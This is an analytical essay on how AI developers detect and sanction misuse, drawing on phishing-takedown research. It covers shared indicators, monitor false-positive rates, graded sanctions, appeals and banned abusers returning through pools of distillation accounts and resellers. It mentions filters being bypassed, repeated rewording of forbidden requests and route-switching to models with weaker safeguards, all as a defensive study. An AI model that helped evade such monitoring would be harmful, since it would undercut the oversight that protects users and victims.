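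Developers do share information about fraud and propaganda outside the agreement. Anthropic warned other developers about the dating-app studio, and a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to an influence operation. But this sharing depends on someone deciding, case by case, that a particular company ought to know. An exchange like APWG's would send the details to every member, so no one would have to guess who needed them.

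### Privacy and mistakes

Unlike a phishing address, which identifies a web page, an indicator from an AI account may identify a person. When a developer shares it, other companies learn that somebody suspects that person of a crime, even if they have no relationship with the person. OpenAI says a meaningful share of the activity it investigates falls into a "gray zone", where the same request could be innocent or abusive depending on the context, so some of the people a developer suspects will be innocent.

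If companies act automatically on a shared warning, they can repeat the mistakes of the company that sent it. Suppose a developer shares a list of 1,000 accounts it has banned, 20 of them wrongly. If five other developers ban every match, the owners of those 20 accounts could lose access to all six companies' models. Appeals would also be difficult, because the other five developers would have no evidence of their own to reconsider.

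Some people would also try to put false information into the system. The Chinese user who planned the campaign against Takaichi described reporting dissidents' social media accounts for invented violations, sometimes with AI-generated screenshots as evidence. The user claimed that colleagues had provoked one dissident, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about the replies. OpenAI couldn't confirm that the complaints were sent, but X had restricted Hui Bo's account. The same people would have a strong reason to target a shared list of AI abusers, because deceiving one developer could cut a dissident off from all of them.

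A shared warning, like a report from a victim's bank, should therefore lead to a review of the account. A review takes more effort than an automatic ban and is possible only if the second developer still has records to look at.

### Commercial secrecy and antitrust law

Olson's argument about investment applies less well to AI developers. A takedown company sells its ability to find phishing sites, so sharing its feed gives away its product, whereas AI developers make their money from models. A developer may still worry that sharing indicators would reveal how its monitoring works, who its customers are, or how much abuse it has, but it could share an indicator such as an email address without revealing most of this.

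American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, is another possible obstacle. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of an investigation may deter AI companies even from cooperation that clearly benefits the public. The effect is hard to measure because, as the International Center for Law & Economics points out, the main harm is the collaborations that never happen. It gives the example of a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but only those already public. Antitrust concerns may have been the reason, but companies also have other reasons to keep unreleased models from rivals.

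In February 2026, the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice asked for comments on new guidance for collaboration between competitors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to create safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity, which are conditions under which companies can be confident that regulators won't object. An article in Lawfare suggested that Congress could copy the existing antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber threats.

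The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts in its series *The Prompt* what the new guidance should address. Their answers included safe harbours, information sharing and AI collaborations. Clear guidance might be enough for most sharing about misuse, because telling a competitor which email address a fraudster used has little to do with prices or product plans. The legal risk would be greater if developers agreed to refuse a customer, which is another reason for each to make its own decision.

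### Sharing an account without its conversations

Suppose a developer finds and bans "Daniel", the scammer who lured Ruth to a fake trading site. His conversations with the model contain Ruth's replies, and probably those of other victims, so the developer doesn't want to share them with other developers. It could send them a short record instead.

| What the record contains | How another developer could use it | What could go wrong |
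|---|---|---|
| Email address used to open the account | Look for an account with the same address | He may have used a different one |
| Domain name of the fake trading site | Search for requests that mention it | He may have replaced the site |
| Phone number he gave to victims | Search for it in drafts and profiles | It may later belong to somebody else |
| Type of misuse, and how certain the developer is | Decide how soon to investigate | The judgement may be wrong |
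| Dates of the first known misuse and the ban | Check which of its own records to search | The fraud may have started earlier |

The email address used to register an account can be useful. In one of OpenAI's 2025 cases, someone had reportedly sent phishing messages from the address they used to sign up for ChatGPT.

The developer could scramble the address and phone number with a hash function, which always turns the same input into the same string of characters. Other developers would scramble their own customers' details the same way and look for matches, so they wouldn't learn the details of anyone who wasn't already their customer. This offers only limited protection for phone numbers, because there are few enough of them that a computer can scramble every possible number and see which one matches. A trusted third party could hold the list and do the comparison instead.

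Suppose another developer finds an account with Daniel's email address. It contains forty requests to make friendly messages sound more natural in English, which wouldn't normally attract attention. An investigator who has seen the warning reads the requests together and finds the same story about a broken crane, addressed to eleven different people. If the investigator finds only letters to a pen friend, the developer leaves the account open.

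If the first developer leaves out the conversations, the other developer can't check why the first one thought Daniel was a fraudster, and it can't find him if he opened his account with new details. The original messages would let it search for the same script under any name, including in accounts run by Daniel's colleagues. An investigator could partly make up for the missing messages by describing the method in general terms, such as an oil-rig engineer who moves from romance to a trading site, without quoting anybody. But searching for a description is less precise than searching for an exact sentence.

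The dates in these records would also make it possible to repeat the 2008 phishing study for AI. A third party could match the accounts that two developers had banned and calculate how long the same people stayed active on one service after losing access to the other. Matching would miss anyone who changed all their details, but the third party could publish the average delay without identifying any user. No developer appears to have published such a figure.

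## Choosing a sanction and avoiding wrongful bans

Reviewing an account before acting on an alert gives a scammer more time to work, but skipping the review risks cutting off an innocent user. Blocklist operators face the same choice, because wrongly listing a legitimate site shows its visitors a warning and turns them away.

*Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) measured the delay and errors in PhishTank's volunteer checks. PhishTank shares an address with other defenders only after enough volunteers have voted on whether it is phishing. Between February and September 2007, a decision took a mean of 46 hours and a median of 15. About 12% of the 200,908 reported addresses went offline before the voting finished.

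A security company that used its own employees to check sites confirmed them far faster than PhishTank did. For ordinary phishing sites on both lists, PhishTank received the report 11 minutes sooner on average but confirmed it 16 hours later. The company confirmed sites an average of 8 seconds after recording them. That figure probably leaves out most of the work, since Moore and Clayton suspect that one employee often entered and approved an address in a single step. They couldn't compare accuracy, because the company's list didn't show which reports it had rejected.

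The volunteers voted to reject 5,295 bad reports, or 3%, most of which seem to have been honest mistakes, such as links from ordinary spam. People who had reported only one address were wrong 44% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the most active reporters. But the volunteers also confirmed as phishing at least 39 addresses they later had to clear, most of them belonging to real banks. For a time, PhishTank listed eBay's main address as a phishing site. These are only the mistakes that somebody disputed, so the true number was probably higher.

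Much of the delay did not improve accuracy. The rock-phish gang put a different link in each message, and volunteers spent 62% of their votes on these links, which led to only 3,260 domains. If PhishTank had grouped the links by domain, volunteers could have judged each domain once. A developer can save time in the same way by grouping the accounts behind one operation, such as the 29 that the man in Bangladesh used for fake political news, and reviewing them together.

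### Innocent owners

A defender who correctly identifies a phishing page can still punish the wrong person, because many phishing pages sit on hacked websites. Estimates of how many vary widely. *Characterizing and Mitigating Phishing Attacks at ccTLD Scale* (Moura, Daniels and colleagues, 2024) found that about 80% of 28,754 phishing domains under .nl, .ie and .be were hacked. *Phishing Landscape 2026* (Strutt and Piscitello, 2026) puts the share at about a quarter across all top-level domains. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) classes only 10.7% of 1.52 million malicious domains as hacked, but it also covers other kinds of abuse.

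The estimates differ partly because criminals buy some domain endings far more than others, and partly because researchers treat doubtful cases differently. Strutt and Piscitello count a domain as hacked unless they find signs that a criminal registered it. *A Longitudinal Study* counts a domain as the criminal's unless it is popular or was at least three years old when a scanner first flagged it. It describes the result, more than 160,000 domains, as a conservative lower bound.

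ICANN's *Compliance With DNS Abuse Obligations*, its guidance on the 2024 contract duty, uses two invented cases to show how a registrar's response can differ. In the first, a new customer registered a domain five days ago, and it contains only a copy of a bank's login page. The registrar suspends the domain within two business days. In the second, a phishing page appears on a three-year-old domain that a car-dealership franchise uses for its email and its branches' websites. Suspending the domain would cut off the email and all the websites, so the registrar tells the owner to remove the page by a set date.

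A registry can also give notice before suspending a domain. According to Moura and colleagues, the Dutch registry waited 66 hours before suspending a phishing domain and the Irish registry waited 30 days, while the Belgian registry acted as soon as possible.

An AI customer whose API key has been stolen is in the same position as the car-dealership franchise. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes how the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole their targets' AI keys from the targets' software suppliers. They used one of these keys for roughly three weeks, during which they broke into a French retail chain and worked on an online shop for stolen card details.

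Banning the company that owned the key would have punished a victim and might have shut down products it had built on Claude. A better response is to cancel the key, tell the customer and issue a replacement. This stops the thief's access at once and interrupts the customer's only until the new key is in place.

The developer first has to work out whether the customer is a victim or the offender, and ICANN's clues help here too. If an account has made ordinary business requests for two years and then starts scanning strangers' networks from a new location, someone has probably stolen its key. If the account is a week old and has done nothing else, it more likely belongs to the attacker. These clues can mislead, because a patient criminal can let an account age before using it, as some do with domains.

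### Why most flagged accounts can be innocent

Even an accurate monitor will flag mostly innocent people if misuse is rare. Suppose a developer has 100 million accounts, of which 10,000 are misusing the model, and its monitor flags 95% of the misusers and 0.1% of everyone else. The monitor would flag 9,500 misusers and 99,990 innocent people. If the developer banned every flagged account, it would ban more than ten innocent people for every misuser.

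A second check can greatly improve this. Suppose a reviewer examines every flagged account, confirms 90% of the guilty ones and wrongly confirms 2% of the innocent ones.

| Stage | Misusers | Innocent users | Share guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 10,000 | 99,990,000 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the monitor | 9,500 | 99,990 | 9% |
| Confirmed by the reviewer | 8,550 | 2,000 | 81% |

The same result follows from the odds of guilt, which start at 1 to 9,999. Each check multiplies the odds by the share of guilty accounts it flags, divided by the share of innocent accounts it flags. That ratio is 0.95/0.001 = 950 for the monitor and 0.90/0.02 = 45 for the reviewer. The final odds are 950 × 45 / 9,999, or about 4.3 to 1, which is an 81% probability of guilt.

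This calculation assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the monitor's. PhishTank's experience suggests that independence is hard to achieve. Of the 42 decisions that Moore and Clayton saw reversed, 12 had been unanimous, so asking several people hadn't prevented the error. They also identified 161 volunteers who cast most of their votes on reports that split the voters. These volunteers had voted on the same reports as one another nearly 90 times as often as chance would predict. Part of this overlap comes from how Moore and Clayton chose the group, since only about 3% of reports split the voters, but they think it also shows well-meaning people making the same mistakes.

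A second AI model that reads the same conversation could easily make the same mistake as the first, such as taking a crime novel for a real plan. If the second check repeated half of the monitor's false alarms, only 15% of the accounts it confirmed would be guilty. The second check should therefore use different evidence where possible, such as payment details, the account's history or a complaint from a victim.

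The second check also takes time and clears some misusers, 950 of them in the example. A team of 100 reviewers who each handle 40 accounts a day would need 27 days to review the flagged accounts, and the average account would wait about two weeks. The developer can have the most dangerous cases reviewed first, but the others will then wait longer.

How much checking is necessary depends on how common the abuse is. If 10 million of the 100 million accounts are fakes that resellers opened in bulk, the same monitor would flag 9.5 million fakes and 90,000 genuine accounts, so 99% of the flagged accounts would be fake. Banning bulk fakes automatically is reasonable if the 90,000 genuine users have an easy way to appeal. The same procedure would be disastrous for suspected bomb-makers, because they are much rarer and a far larger share of the banned accounts would belong to innocent people.

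### From refusal to a ban

The right sanction also depends on what is at stake. Let p be the chance that a user is guilty, B the harm that a sanction would prevent if they are, and C the harm it would do to them if they are innocent. The sanction is worthwhile if

p × B > (1 − p) × C.

B has to be more than ten times C if p is 9%, but only about a quarter of C if p is 81%. A refusal does very little harm to an innocent user, so a developer can refuse on weak evidence. A ban can stop a company's products from working, so justifying one takes much stronger evidence or a much greater danger.

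O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, drew up an early list of what a developer can do when a released model turns out to be dangerous. They were concerned with catastrophes, whether from misuse or from the model's own behaviour. Their options fall into five groups:

- blocking particular users, or allowing only approved ones;
- limiting how often people can use the model;
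- removing abilities or features;
- forbidding particular uses;
- shutting the model down.

In one invented case, a company lets customers send many more prompts per hour, and someone uses the extra capacity to run AI agents that destabilise a small country's government. The company restores a limit for everyone except pre-approved customers such as emergency services. In the other, attackers defeat a model's filters faster than the company can repair them, and the model gives out a method for making airborne rabies. The company withdraws the model even from approved customers, because attackers could hack their accounts.

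Both responses affect many innocent users because the company can't tell which users are offenders. Something similar happened in June 2026, when the American government barred foreign nationals from using two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on July 1, nearly three weeks later.

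Another sanction, which isn't on the 2023 list, is to send a single request to a weaker model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or distillation. When they detect one, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that some of the requests were harmless. An innocent biologist still gets an answer, so wrongly rerouting a request does less harm than wrongly refusing it. But rerouting prevents only the harm that the stronger model would have added. It would do little to stop a romance scam, since the weaker model can write the messages too.

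Anthropic set these classifiers to block some probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. It tightened them after researchers at Amazon found a way around the safeguards. The new version blocks their technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic itself says several weaker models could find the same software flaws that the technique had revealed. B in the formula was therefore small, and it isn't obvious that the change justified the burden on programmers.

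A possible scale, from the mildest step to the most severe, looks like this:

| Step | What an innocent user loses | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | One answer | Weak evidence, and an answer that could be dangerous |
| Rerouting to a weaker model | Some quality | Weak evidence, and a danger that comes from the stronger model |
| Rate limit | Speed | Moderate evidence of fraud or propaganda that needs many messages |
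| Loss of a feature | One kind of work | Moderate evidence that the user is misusing that feature, such as tools for running code |
| New API key | Access until the customer installs it | Signs that someone has stolen the old key |
| Suspension | All access for a few days | Strong evidence, or moderate evidence of severe harm under way |
| Permanent ban | The account | Strong evidence from more than one source |

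Rate limits work against operations such as the dating-app studio, which needed about 170,000 messages a day, but not against someone who needs one answer. The Frontier Model Forum says its members typically match the response to the severity of the threat. Common steps include blocking an answer, ending the session, sending the case to a human reviewer and, in severe cases, going to the police.

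### Acting before the review is finished

A developer whose only sanction is a permanent ban has to choose between waiting weeks for a review and acting on a 9% chance of guilt. A temporary restriction avoids this choice, because the developer can impose it within minutes, review the account, and then either lift the restriction or make it permanent. O'Brien and colleagues suggest automatic triggers for dangers that develop quickly and human decisions for cases that need careful thought.

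Suppose a monitor sees an AI agent trying to break into a company's network. Pausing the agent's tools for a day might stop an attack that would otherwise succeed in three hours. But if the user is a security tester with the company's permission, they lose a day's work.

The temporary step still has to be narrow. If the developer in the base-rate example suspended every flagged account until a reviewer reached it, nearly 100,000 innocent people would lose access for an average of two weeks. The developer should suspend accounts only in the most dangerous cases, which reviewers can reach within hours, and restrict a single feature for the rest. A restriction that expires unless someone renews it would also protect people whose cases get stuck in the queue.

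A serious objection to early action is that it alerts the offender. Someone who notices a restriction can save their work, move to another account and warn their colleagues before investigators have traced the whole group. If users are told when a request is rerouted, an abuser can also try different wordings until one gets through. Police sometimes leave a criminal website up for similar reasons.

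A developer could restrict the account secretly, but an innocent user can't appeal against a restriction they don't know about. Secrecy can also damage trust. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic had covertly limited how well Claude Fable 5 could be used for AI research. Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day of the launch, after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Hidden limits on suspected criminals affect far fewer people, but some of those suspects will be innocent too.

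Watching and waiting makes sense when another day of misuse does little harm, as with a propaganda network that has no readers yet. The developer should set a deadline, or the investigation may drag on while the network finds an audience. Waiting is much harder to justify during a break-in or while victims are sending money. In those cases the developer should act at once and accept that it may lose track of some accomplices. It can tell the user that access is limited and how to appeal without revealing what triggered the decision.

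### Appeals

Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many users appeal and how many bans it overturns. The 2024 figures come from its *Platform Security* (2025), and the later ones come from its reports for the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
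| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose about eightfold and successful appeals about 25-fold, while the share of banned users who appealed hardly changed, at about 3.5%. A larger share of the bans may have been mistakes, or Anthropic's reviewers may have become more willing to reverse bans. We can't tell which from the published figures, because they don't include the reasons for the bans. Besides misuse, Anthropic bans people for opening accounts in unsupported countries and for breaking its terms of service, and a change in the mix of reasons could affect how many appeals succeed.

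The number of wrongful bans is also uncertain. The 42,000 successful appeals are close to a minimum, since some innocent people will have given up or opened another account instead of appealing. If users who didn't appeal had been innocent as often as those who did, there would have been about 1.2 million wrongful bans in six months. That is almost certainly far too high, because people who open fake accounts in bulk have little reason to appeal. Anthropic could narrow the range by having reviewers examine a random sample of bans that nobody appealed.

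According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, banned users can log in to reach the appeal form, and the company replies as soon as it can. People banned from its consumer plans for misuse can still export their data, which makes a mistaken ban less harmful. A business whose product has stopped working needs an answer within hours, so developers should publish how long appeals take as well as how many succeed.

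### Reading conversations to decide

Checking a flagged account usually means someone reads private conversations. In the base-rate example, reviewers would read the conversations of 99,990 innocent people to confirm 8,550 misusers. If the developer first ran an automated check that was as accurate as the reviewers but made different mistakes, staff would read conversations from only 10,550 accounts, 2,000 of them belonging to innocent people.

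Some misuse is visible only across many requests, so the developer also has to store them. In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring business customers of its most capable models to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days, even if they had previously arranged for it to keep nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations on a forbidden request, hoping one will work. By default, no employee could read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could read them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each access.

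Many customers still objected. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the models and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them. Anthropic dropped the requirement in September after discussions with more than 100 business customers. It had argued that it needed the records partly to protect those customers, because credential theft was hard to detect without monitoring.

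Under the system Anthropic plans to introduce instead, the records stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, and the customer decides who reviews flagged activity. This could work well when someone has stolen an API key, since the customer knows which requests aren't its own. But an offending customer, such as the dating-app studio, would be in charge of investigating itself. Anthropic should therefore offer this system only to companies it has vetted.

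Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.1 without any stored records. That protects their privacy, but it could make a mistaken ban harder to correct. If Anthropic wrongly bans one of these customers, its reviewers will have no conversations to check, and the customer will have to use its own files to prove its innocence.

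## How abusers come back after removal

How much a removal hurts depends on how easily the target can replace the site, machine or account that defenders closed. A replacement takes money and time to set up, and an abuser earns nothing until it works. A fraudster with spare accounts may lose only a few minutes, while a mistaken ban can stop a business for days.

### A gang built to survive takedown

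Moore and Clayton cite an estimate that the rock-phish gang sent between a third and a half of all phishing email in early 2007. An ordinary phisher usually put a page on one hacked machine, so deleting the page ended the attack. The gang instead split its attacks into parts it could replace separately.

One phishing gang hacked a pool of machines and installed a program on each that relayed visitors' requests to a central server, which held up to 20 fake bank websites. It also bought domains with short, meaningless names. Several domains shared each machine, and every machine could show every bank's page. When an internet provider disconnected a machine, its domains switched to the others, and when a registrar suspended a domain, the rest kept working.

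Over eight weeks, Moore and Clayton found 421 of the gang's domains and 125 of its machines, which it used to imitate 24 organisations. Defenders were constantly removing some of them, but after one complete outage at the start of the study, at least one domain and two machines were always working.

During the study, the gang introduced fast-flux, moving each domain to five different hacked machines after a short time. The fast-flux domains used a total of 4,287 machines. When presenting the paper, Moore and Clayton said this showed how cheap hacked machines were.

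| 2007 | Number | Mean lifetime | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing sites | 1,695 | 62 hours | 20 hours |
| Rock-phish domains | 421 | 95 hours | 55 hours |
| Rock-phish machines | 125 | 172 hours | 26 hours |
| Fast-flux domains | 57 | 196 hours | 111 hours |
| Fast-flux machines | 4,287 | 139 hours | 18 hours |

Quick replacement probably explains only part of the difference. Moore and Clayton suggest that the split design also confused defenders, because the registrar saw a domain that didn't resemble a bank's name and the machine's owner saw no bank pages. The fast-flux average comes from only 57 domains. Moore and Clayton's 2008 comparison of criminal websites found lower means for both rock-phish and fast-flux domains.

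### What the daily counts show

Moore and Clayton also counted how many domains and machines the gang added and lost each day, and calculated how closely the counts moved together.

| Daily counts | Correlation | Variation explained | What Moore and Clayton inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines added and machines removed | 0.74 | 55% | The gang replaced machines automatically |
| Domains added and domains removed | 0.34 | 12% | The gang chose and bought domains by hand |
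| Domains removed and machines removed | 0.14 | 2% | Registrars and internet providers were not coordinating |

Automatic replacement of machines makes sense, since the gang had a stock of them and used them to send spam when it didn't need them for phishing. Domains cost money, and buying them was harder to automate. The gang also bought domains for reasons other than replacing lost ones. In March 2007 it kept buying .hk domains from one slow registrar although its earlier domains still worked, perhaps because spam filters had started blocking the earlier ones.

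But a correlation can't show what caused what. If the gang replaced its own machines on a schedule, the two counts would rise and fall together even if internet providers did nothing. Same-day counts can also miss a real connection. If the gang bought each new domain three days after losing an old one, every purchase could be a replacement and the correlation could still be low.

The inference that defenders weren't cooperating is the weakest. With about 56 days of data, a correlation of 0.14 could easily be due to chance. Even a true correlation of zero wouldn't prove the inference, since a well-coordinated team might decide to suspend the domains and ignore the machines. The case for automatic replacement is stronger because Moore and Clayton also saw domains switch to working machines when others failed.

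### Removing what is expensive to replace

Suppose a site earns a criminal *v* pounds a day and defenders remove it after *L* days. Replacing it costs *c* pounds and takes *d* days. Each cycle then lasts *L* + *d* days, earns *vL* and costs *c*, so the profit per day is

(*vL* − *c*) / (*L* + *d*).

The criminal loses money if *L*, the time a site stays up, is less than *c*/*v*, the cost of replacing the site divided by its daily earnings. If a site earns £100 a day and a new hacked machine costs £5, the criminal recovers that cost in 72 minutes, and a takedown every 24 hours hardly affects the business. If the replacement costs £300, recovering the cost takes three days, and the criminal loses £200 on each site taken down after 24 hours.

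Removal therefore works best on whatever costs the abuser most to replace, relative to what it earns. Often that is something many sites share. The rock-phish sites failed completely only once, when the gang lost all the machines that told browsers where to find its domains. Yet nobody was systematically suspending those machines' domain names, which existed only for the fraud. Moore and Clayton expected the gang to work around such suspensions, but with slightly less flexibility.

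An abuser can also save money by moving to a company that hasn't dealt with abuse before. Phishing sites appeared on the free Italian host alice.it in April 2007, and the host removed none of them until early May. After that it acted much faster. The gang's .hk and .cn domains also lasted far longer in their first month of use than in later months. A new AI developer or reseller could give abusers the same opportunity.

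Abusers can now replace some of what they lose with less work than in 2007. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that used AI to register domains and set up hosting for its phishing emails, which the rock-phish gang seems to have done by hand. The group's AI agents also checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if they had, rebuilt it until it was no longer detected.

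Abusers often keep the parts they don't need to change, which can help defenders recognise a replacement. In *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (2026), Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues examined 1,300 phishing kits from 2020 to 2023 and found that their main components were very similar or even identical. For example, 126 kits blocked visitors using almost the same list of internet addresses. A defender who knows a kit's code can recognise it on a new domain, though this will get harder if AI makes the code easy to rewrite.

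### The disruption of Outsider Enterprise

If phishing sites are cheap to replace, the business that supplies them should be a better target. Outsider Enterprise, a group based in China, rented out a phishing kit for as little as $88 a week. According to CyberScoop's *FBI takes down massive China-based cybercrime network that caused $1.9B in losses*, the group's customers sent messages about missed parcels and unpaid tolls to people in 55 countries, and investigators traced nearly 3.9 million stolen credit cards to its domains.

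In June 2026, the FBI, Google and the network company Lumen acted against the whole service. They seized the domains of its main administration servers, its online shop, about $100,000 from its payment wallets, and thousands of domains registered through American companies.

The service shrank but didn't disappear. The security company Group-IB found more than 700 new phishing pages made with the kit within a month. It had found more than 100,000 between December 2025 and May 2026, or about 17,000 a month, so the new pages came to roughly 4% of the earlier rate. But *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages* (Mascellino, 2026) also describes the 700 as domains, and Group-IB had linked about 10,000 domains to the kit before the operation. If those 10,000 all came from the same six months, 700 would be about 42% of the earlier monthly rate. Activity could therefore have fallen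 by anywhere from about 60% to 96%, and neither figure includes customers who switched to another kit.

Other kits were available. Kapko (2026) reports in *Microsoft and partners disrupt vast Chinese-language phishing kit ecosystem* that Microsoft and its partners acted in October 2026 against a different group of Chinese-language kits, which criminals had used to send more than a billion messages in under ten months.

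People are harder to replace than servers, but Google said it didn't know the real names of anyone behind Outsider. An investigation by Microsoft and the cryptocurrency company Coinbase led to arrests over another phishing kit, EvilTokens (Roberts, 2026, *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind 'EvilTokens'*). But even arrests may not stop a service's customers. Days after Chinese police reportedly arrested several people connected to a network that spreads malware rather than phishing pages, its affiliates were registering hundreds of new domains, according to DomainTools' *Chinese Malware Delivery Domains Part V* (2026).

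The FBI's most useful find may have been information about Outsider's customers, which it got through one of Outsider's Telegram bots. Group-IB counted just over 230 buyers in the main Telegram group. If they made most of the 100,000 pages, they made an average of hundreds each. Pursuing a few hundred people is difficult, especially across borders, but it may be more realistic than removing 17,000 pages a month indefinitely.

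### Making abuse more expensive to start

Defenders can also raise the cost of a replacement before the abuser buys it. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025), a study funded by ICANN, examined which features attract phishers to some registrars and domain endings. The researchers counted about 14,500 domains that criminals had registered for phishing across 1,066 combinations of registrar and ending. They used a statistical model to estimate how the count varied with each feature while the others stayed the same.

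| Feature | Difference in malicious domains |
|---|---|
| An API for registering domains or opening accounts | 401% more |
| Free web hosting | 88% more |
| Each dollar of discount | 49% more |
| Restrictions on registration | 63% fewer |
| Checks that the buyer's email address or phone number works | 70% fewer |
| Payment by bank transfer | 74% fewer |
| Free security certificates | 81% fewer |

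Most of this fits the idea that abusers go where replacement is cheap and easy to automate. But these are all correlations, and the last row shows why they shouldn't be read as effects. There is no obvious reason a free certificate would deter a phisher, and registrars that offer one probably differ in other ways that the model didn't capture.

Takedown speed made almost no difference in the model, but this doesn't show that registrars can safely be slow. Nosyk and colleagues counted only domains suspended within a month, so a registrar that ignored every complaint would appear to have no malicious domains. The domains they timed lasted only about an hour on average. The study therefore compares fast takedown with very fast takedown, and can't show whether criminals would flock to a registrar that took weeks.

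Checks also put off some honest customers. ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) says this didn't appear to happen, but the study itself is more cautious. In the study's second model, which compared malicious domains with legitimate ones, restrictions lowered the odds of a domain being malicious by only 19%. If malicious registrations fell by 63% and the odds fell by just 19%, legitimate registrations must have fallen by about 54%. The two models use different data, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests the opposite of ICANN's summary.

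Strict rules can also move abuse elsewhere. Nosyk and colleagues cite earlier research on China's .cn domains, which found that spammers switched to other domain endings after the registry tightened its requirements and raised the minimum price from about 15 cents to $10. Identity checks don't always work. ICANN points out that Denmark's .dk and China's .cn both check identities, but .dk has little abuse while .cn is among the most abused.

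Displacement matters less when abusers have few alternatives. CircleID's *Cybercriminals are driving significant domain name market demand* reports that five registrars accounted for half of all blocklisted domains created in 2025. Stricter entry requirements at those five could have a large effect, at least until criminals found another cheap seller.

### Banned users who return to AI services

Abusers also return after AI developers remove them. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that Stop News, a Russian influence operation it had disrupted a year earlier, was back. The operators had new ChatGPT accounts but still wrote for websites posing as the same African and British news outlets. They made far fewer images than before. VIGINUM, a French government agency that tracks foreign influence campaigns, noted that the operation's use of AI images fell sharply after OpenAI and Meta published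 reports about it.

New accounts were evidently easy to get. The operators kept the names of their news outlets, perhaps because building new outlets would have taken more work, and keeping the names would have made the operators easier to recognise. The ban may have done them little harm, though they also had little to lose, since their main African account on X had 172 followers.

OpenAI says that large scam centres very often respond to a ban by starting again with some changes to their behaviour. When WhatsApp banned the fake investment groups run by one scam operation in Cambodia, the scammers had to explain to their victims why the groups had vanished. They told them that a competitor had made false reports. Victims who become suspicious may not come back, and they are harder to replace than an account, which a scammer can open in minutes.

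Blocking a country is a weak barrier on its own. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, but the people behind two campaigns described in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reached it through VPNs, which make users appear to be somewhere else. In its work reports, one group also discussed creating backup social media accounts in case a platform closed the main ones. Neither campaign attracted much attention.

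### Thousands of accounts for one customer

The largest sets of replacement accounts that Anthropic has described belonged to companies using distillation to copy its models. Developers legitimately distill their own models, but Anthropic forbids others to distill Claude covertly. Anthropic attributes such campaigns to seven Chinese companies and gives the number of exchanges for five of them.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Accounts mentioned |
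|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Not given |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day campaign |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 |

Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders can't check its attributions. The exchange counts are easier to trust because they come from requests to Anthropic's own service. They cover different periods, so they don't show which company was copying fastest.

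Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, and the traffic quickly moved to the second. A spare pool reduces the delay *d* in the formula for the criminal's profit almost to zero. The cost *c* per exchange is also small. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. If a new account cost $10, banning every account once a day would add just over one cent per exchange. Banning each account within an hour would add about 28 cents, which might make copying unattractive.

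Companies in countries where Claude isn't available usually get accounts from resellers, who open them with false identities and fake or stolen cards. Some accounts in Alibaba's pools also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so acting against one reseller could affect several companies. Anthropic says it tries to trace accounts to the organisation using them instead of banning them one by one.

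Some companies had other ways to get Claude's answers. MiniMax set up its own reselling service through a shell company, and SenseTime bought conversations that intermediaries had recorded. Banning SenseTime's own accounts would not have stopped those purchases.

Better safeguards can also send abusers to other models. Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable, but Fable's safeguards made the results worse and Zhipu gave up. Its employees then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards, so the total amount of copying may not have fallen.

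### What a developer can take away

A developer can ban more than an account. The abuser's cost of returning depends on which of these the developer can recognise next time.

| What the developer bans | What the abuser needs to return | Who else may suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Account | A new email address | Anyone sharing the account |
| Payment method | Another card, which may be virtual or stolen | The real owner of a stolen card |
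| Verified identity | Another person's documents | A victim of identity theft |
| Organisation | A shell company or an intermediary | Employees who did nothing wrong |
| Reseller | Another reseller | The reseller's honest customers |

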